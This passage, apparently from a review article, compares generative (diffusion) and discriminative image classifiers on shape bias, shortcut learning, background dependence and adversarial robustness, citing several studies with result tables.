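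In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) found an even simpler explanation for Imagen's results. Imagen's classifier shrinks every picture to 64 × 64 pixels, which removes fine texture. The researchers blurred the test images for OpenCLIP, an open-source version of CLIP, without retraining it. Error consistency in the table measures how often a model and a person are both right or both wrong on the same images, corrected for chance.

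| Model | Shape bias (%) | Accuracy on the 17 datasets (%) | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96 | 72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 99 | 71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 93 | 69 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP | 60 | 78 | 0.28 |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 | 91 | 75 | 0.35 |
| OpenCLIP, blurred images | 96 | 72 | 0.37 |

Blurred images gave OpenCLIP the same shape bias as people and made its errors more human-like than Imagen's. Blur doesn't explain Stable Diffusion's shape bias of 93%, because that model received 512 × 512 images. But Stable Diffusion's errors were no more human-like than those of ordinary OpenCLIP.

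Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, varied the training objective of energy-based models while keeping the network and data fixed. In all six comparisons with people, the best models combined generative and discriminative training. The fully generative models learned only p(x), without labels, so their results provide little evidence about diffusion models trained with labels.

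### Shortcuts in the training data

A classifier can also fail because it learned a shortcut. If most training photographs of water birds show water, the classifier may rely on the background and mislabel a water bird photographed on land. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li and colleagues tested whether generative classifiers avoid such shortcuts, since they have to model the bird as well as the background.

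Every model was trained from scratch, and settings were chosen without looking at the shifted data. The discriminative image classifiers were ResNets trained either in the ordinary way or with one of three methods designed to counter shortcuts. The generative classifiers were latent diffusion models for images and an autoregressive language model for the text dataset CivilComments. The table gives accuracy in per cent on shifted data or on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy.

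| Dataset and task | Ordinary training | Best discriminative method | Generative classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird, misleading backgrounds | 32.2 | 32.9 | 79.4 |
| CelebA: blond hair, which is rare among men in the data | 50.5 | 68.9 | 69.4 |
| Camelyon17: tissue images from a new hospital | 78.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| FMoW: satellite images from other years and regions | 27.5 | 31.8 | 35.8 |
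| CivilComments: toxic comments | 53.3 | 58.1 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did best on all five datasets, although its lead on CelebA was only half a point. It was also the most accurate on unshifted data for three of them. On CivilComments, it was much less accurate on unshifted data than ordinary training, with 79.8% against 90.6%.

Li and colleagues attribute the advantage to generative models continuing to learn after they have picked up the shortcut. A discriminative model that has learned the shortcut classifies most training examples confidently and correctly, so its loss is low and drives little further learning. A generative model can always improve its description of an example, and its gradients stayed large throughout training. To check whether modelling the input is enough, they trained a language model of the same size to predict both the text and its label. Its accuracy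 on the hardest group was 35.4%, about the same as with label prediction alone (35.7%). A model trained to predict the text given the label reached 61.4%. Model size doesn't seem to explain the image results either, since larger ResNets did no better on Waterbirds.

Li and colleagues used a two-class simulation to study when the advantage should appear. One feature always reflects the true class, a second (the shortcut) agrees with it 90% of the time, and about a thousand others are noise. When the true feature varied little, a simple generative method ignored the shortcut after as few as 16 training examples, while logistic regression, a discriminative method, relied on the shortcut until it was trained on thousands. When the true feature was four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. Discriminative training also did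 better when the noise features varied little. Generative classifiers thus favour features that are consistent within a class, which helps only if the true features are the consistent ones.

### Backgrounds, object size and image style

Diffusion classifiers can depend heavily on backgrounds too. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a Stable Diffusion 2 classifier with an OpenCLIP model that uses the same text encoder. They replaced the backgrounds of 525 photographs from 20 ImageNet classes.

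| Background | Stable Diffusion 2 (%) | OpenCLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.43 | 97.52 |
| Conflicting colour | 76.76 | 92.00 |
| Conflicting texture | 72.38 | 90.10 |
| Removed | 81.30 | 97.14 |

The diffusion classifier lost 15 to 19 points with a conflicting background, while OpenCLIP lost 6 to 7. Fathi and colleagues attribute this to the classifier adding up errors over the whole picture, which gives large areas more weight. Their error maps show more error on the background than on the object. But error that is the same under every label cancels when labels are compared, so the background matters only where the label changes the model's prediction. Maps of the difference in error between two labels would test the explanation more directly.

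Large objects caused a similar problem. The classifier had to choose between a correct caption of several objects and one with a single object changed. It was right 95.28% of the time when the largest object was changed, but only 58.53% of the time when a smaller one was. OpenCLIP's accuracy fell from 99.67% to 76.76%. The diffusion classifier was less likely, though, to give one object the colour or shape of its neighbour. Stable Diffusion 3 showed the same weaknesses and was much less accurate overall.

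These results are compatible with those on Waterbirds. Li and colleagues trained diffusion models on the task and compared them with ResNets trained on the same data, whereas Fathi and colleagues compared two large pretrained models. A generatively trained model can rely less on backgrounds than one alternative does and still rely on them substantially.

The style of the images also matters. Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifiers Understand Compositionality, but Conditions Apply*, tested how well three versions of Stable Diffusion match images with descriptions of objects, colours, positions and numbers. The models did well on images they had generated but clearly worse on images from the other versions. Stable Diffusion 3's performance dropped the most. It generates complex scenes better than the earlier versions, yet it averaged 39% on existing benchmarks, compared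 with their 43%. Using 5% of a target dataset to fit the weights given to each noise level recovered much of the loss, so weights that suit one kind of image may not suit another.

### Natural shifts and worst-case perturbations

Accuracy under a natural shift is the share of new images that a classifier labels correctly, where nobody picked the images to fool it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that it labels correctly under every permitted change, so a classifier can do well on one measure and fail on the other.

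Suppose an image's background has the value +1 or −1 and matches the class 90% of the time. A faint mark on the object has the value +0.02 or −0.02 and always matches the class. An attacker can change each value by up to 0.03. A classifier that uses only the background is 90% accurate with or without an attack, because the attacker can't reverse the background's sign, but it gets every image with a misleading background wrong. A classifier that uses only the mark is right on every image that hasn't been attacked, whatever the background, but the attacker can fool it on all of them.

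Real classifiers show the same gap. One of the discriminative networks in the facial expression study kept 90.74% accuracy under mild random noise but only 16.46% under the gradient attack. At 256 × 256 pixels, that noise moves an image roughly 35 times as far as the attack's limit allows. The 2021 score-based classifier also handled common corruptions about as well as an ordinary network, yet PGD fooled it on every image. Conversely, Li and colleagues cite earlier findings that adversarial robustness does not carry over to natural shifts.

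High shape bias or good results on Waterbirds are therefore not evidence that a diffusion classifier withstands attacks. A good direct test would be to attack the classifiers that Li and colleagues trained, using exact gradients through the encoder, to see whether the networks that avoid shortcuts also resist worst-case perturbations.
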